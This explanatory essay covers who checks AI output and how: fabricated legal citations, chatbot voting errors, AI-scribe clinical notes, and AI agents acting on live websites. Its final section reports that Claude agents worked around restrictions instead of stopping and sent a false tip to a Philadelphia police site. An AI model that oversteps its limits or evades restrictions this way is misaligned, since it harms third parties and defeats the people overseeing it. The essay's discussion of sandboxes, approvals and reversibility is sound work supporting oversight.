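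A study of service workers, cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), found that they failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Warnings have had limited effect. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex maths. The students checked the summaries more often, but not the maths. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that fake citations have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

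When several people share responsibility for a filing, each may assume that someone else has checked it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed one set of filings had broken the rule requiring reasonable inquiry before signing. In a Delaware case, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. He had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

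The Delaware case also shows that a citation lookup can miss false claims about real cases. The judge's July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), describes how the opposing lawyers pointed out invented quotations in the brief. A day later, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. The brief cited one real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries, but that decision is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't mention the principle. A lookup would have passed this citation because the case exists. Brinsa reports that the judge eventually ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

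AI can invent evidence as well as citations. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching a database of decisions would not have exposed this, so someone had to compare the brief with the trial record.

A lookup may catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems get better at finding real cases, because a drop in invented cases does not imply a drop in other errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Hicks also describes tests in which strong models relied on decisions that courts had set aside or conceded points the client didn't need to concede.

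The lawyer who signs the brief can check it most easily, and lawyers were expected to read the decisions they cite long before AI existed. Opposing lawyers and judges can also check, but then the work falls on them, as it does on curl's maintainers. Courts could make it easy again to check that cited decisions exist by running every new filing through lookup software and returning any brief with citations it can't find, after a clerk confirms that they aren't simply missing from the database. Checking that the decisions support the brief's claims takes longer, but courts could speed it up by requiring a link to the exact passage that supports each claim. Reading 30 passages at two minutes each would take an hour instead of ten, although a reader might still need the rest of a decision for context.

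UNC Law Library mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. But the Delaware lawyer had already certified, by signing, that he had made a reasonable inquiry, so another promise may change little. An automatic lookup runs even if the lawyer forgets to check or thinks checking isn't worth the time.

### Chatbot answers about voting

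A person who asks a chatbot when to register to vote usually doesn't know the answer, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. Before the US midterm elections, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The report's figures come from a study of seven products by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

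According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of all answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question:

| Product | Wrong or outdated answers | Company's reply |
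|---|---|---|
| Claude | One in three | Some safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the study used the developer interface |
| Copilot | One in four | Microsoft has improved its answers to election questions |
| ChatGPT | One in ten | The test was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT |

The other four products (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%, assuming each product answered the same number of questions. The nonprofit responded to Anthropic's objection by comparing Claude's developer interface and website, and said the results were similar. OpenAI's reply seems to concern a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, so it doesn't address the error rate in the table.

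In one answer, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A date that is too late is more harmful than one that is too early, which would only lead a voter to register sooner. The voter may not discover the error until after the real deadline, whereas with many other questions the user can correct a wrong answer and try again.

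Other tests have found higher error rates. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. These figures don't show a clear trend, because the questions differed and an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong.

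Voters can check a chatbot's answer on their state's official election site for free in a few minutes. But that site already has the answer, so a voter who always checks there saves little by asking a chatbot. Some voters may not know which site is official, and a chatbot could help them by linking to it.

The companies could check much more efficiently, because one checked answer can serve every voter in a state. If a company's staff confirmed 40 common answers for each of the 50 states, at ten minutes each, they would need about 333 hours, or two months for one person, and they would have to repeat some of the work whenever rules changed. Staff couldn't prepare every answer this way, because polling places and other details vary between thousands of local jurisdictions, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, so the chatbot needs current official data for those.

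According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will display information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that maintains voting details, when US users ask about voting or registration. In 2024, Anthropic announced a trial that would direct Claude's users to the same nonprofit's website. Both take the answer from a maintained record instead of the model's memory. They protect voters only if the product identifies the question as being about voting and the model's own answer doesn't contradict the record. Repeating the October study with and without the display would show how much it helps.

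### AI-written clinical notes

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, which records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the medical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Clinicians who weren't at the consultation may later rely on the note to prescribe a drug or decide on surgery.

In a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5%) included invented material. The clinicians classed 84 of these errors as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major.

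Even an error rate of 1.5% per sentence adds up over a note of about 29 sentences. On average, every five notes contained one major invention and about three major omissions. The study pooled several versions of the software, some much worse than others, so a well-tuned product should do better. Models have also improved since then.

Omissions are harder to notice because the note contains nothing to question. A doctor who reads "no allergies" may remember that the patient mentioned penicillin. If the note leaves out allergies, the doctor has to remember the remark without a prompt.

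Few studies measure how many of these errors doctors correct, but an experiment with a related task gives some idea. Biro and colleagues (also in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025) had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and only one caught all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

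If doctors also missed two-thirds of the major fabrications in clinical notes, about one in eight signed notes would contain a major fabrication. This figure is only illustrative, because the two studies used different software and tasks. Doctors might catch more in notes on patients they have just seen. But the physicians in the message experiment could check each draft against written records, whereas a doctor who signs notes at the end of the day may have to remember 20 conversations.

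Evidence of harm is limited. In a two-month randomised trial at UCLA, which Lukac and colleagues reported in 2025, 238 physicians either used one of two AI scribes or continued as usual. Physicians said the scribes' notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. This is reassuring about common, obvious harms but is weaker evidence about errors that nobody noticed, since a wrong drug history could remain in the record for years before it affects a decision.

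The doctor is the main person who can check an AI scribe's draft. Reading the draft takes a minute or two, but replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes and would probably cancel any time the scribe had saved. If the software doesn't keep the recording, the doctor can't replay it at all. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that the scribe company Nabla erased its recordings, citing data safety, so nobody could compare a transcript with what people had said.

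Keeping the recording until the doctor signs the note would restore the check, though it would require storage and create some privacy risk. If the software also linked each sentence of the note to the matching moment in the recording, the doctor could check a doubtful sentence in seconds. A link to the transcript alone would be weaker, because the software may have transcribed the speech incorrectly. Links don't reveal omissions, so the software would also need to list any symptoms, drugs and decisions from the conversation that are missing from the note.

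Patients could also check the note, since they were present and have only one to read, although they may not recognise a mistaken medical term. Asking them to confirm their drugs, allergies and main symptoms before they leave would take a few minutes, while they and the clinician still remember the conversation.

### Actions by AI agents

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually does no harm until someone acts on it. But an agent that operates software by itself can fill in a form and submit it before anyone has a chance to check and reject it.

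Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported on the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

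Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and the false tip was marked as spam. But spam handling is a poor substitute for a check by the sender, because it leaves the work to the recipient, who never agreed to take part in an AI evaluation. It can also remove messages that look like junk, but a more plausible tip might have got past it and taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

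Errors accumulate when detection is slow. An agent that sent one false tip a day to the police would send about 60 in two months. Someone who reviewed its activity every evening could stop it after the first tip, but the police would already have read that one.

Whether a check can prevent harm depends on how people set up the agent:

| Set-up | What happens before a check | What a check can still do |
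|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent acts on a copy that is cut off from real systems | Prevent any real effect |
| Approval | The agent prepares an action, and other software holds it | Prevent the action |
| Reversible action | The agent changes a real system | Undo the change, if someone notices in time |
| Irreversible action without approval | The agent changes a real system | Limit further damage |

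In a *sandbox*, an agent's actions are again only proposals, which people can check before they have real effects. If the Philadelphia site had been a copy, Claude could have submitted the same tip and Anthropic's staff could have studied it without involving the police. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restores the check, but copies take work to build and may not behave like the real sites. Sandboxes also can't protect people from agents whose jobs require the live internet, such as booking travel or answering customers.

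AI agents need a person's approval before they do anything irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps a day, of which 20 send a message, spend money or submit a form. At a minute per approval, approving every step would take 33 hours a day, while approving only those 20 would take 20 minutes. The person also needs to see the exact text and the recipient, because they can't judge a bare request to "submit the form". If requests come too often, people may approve them without reading them.

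The software around the agent has to enforce the approval. An instruction to ask first is weak protection when the usual problem is that the model works around restrictions. An agent without the password or network access needed to submit a form can't skip the approval by misunderstanding or ignoring an instruction. Developers still have to look for other ways the agent could submit the form, such as a second website that accepts it.

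Making actions reversible takes less human time than approving each one in advance. An email program can hold outgoing messages for an hour, and a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days. The person responsible must check within that period. In Philadelphia, the delay was two months, so even a 30-day period for withdrawing the tip would have expired before anyone used it.
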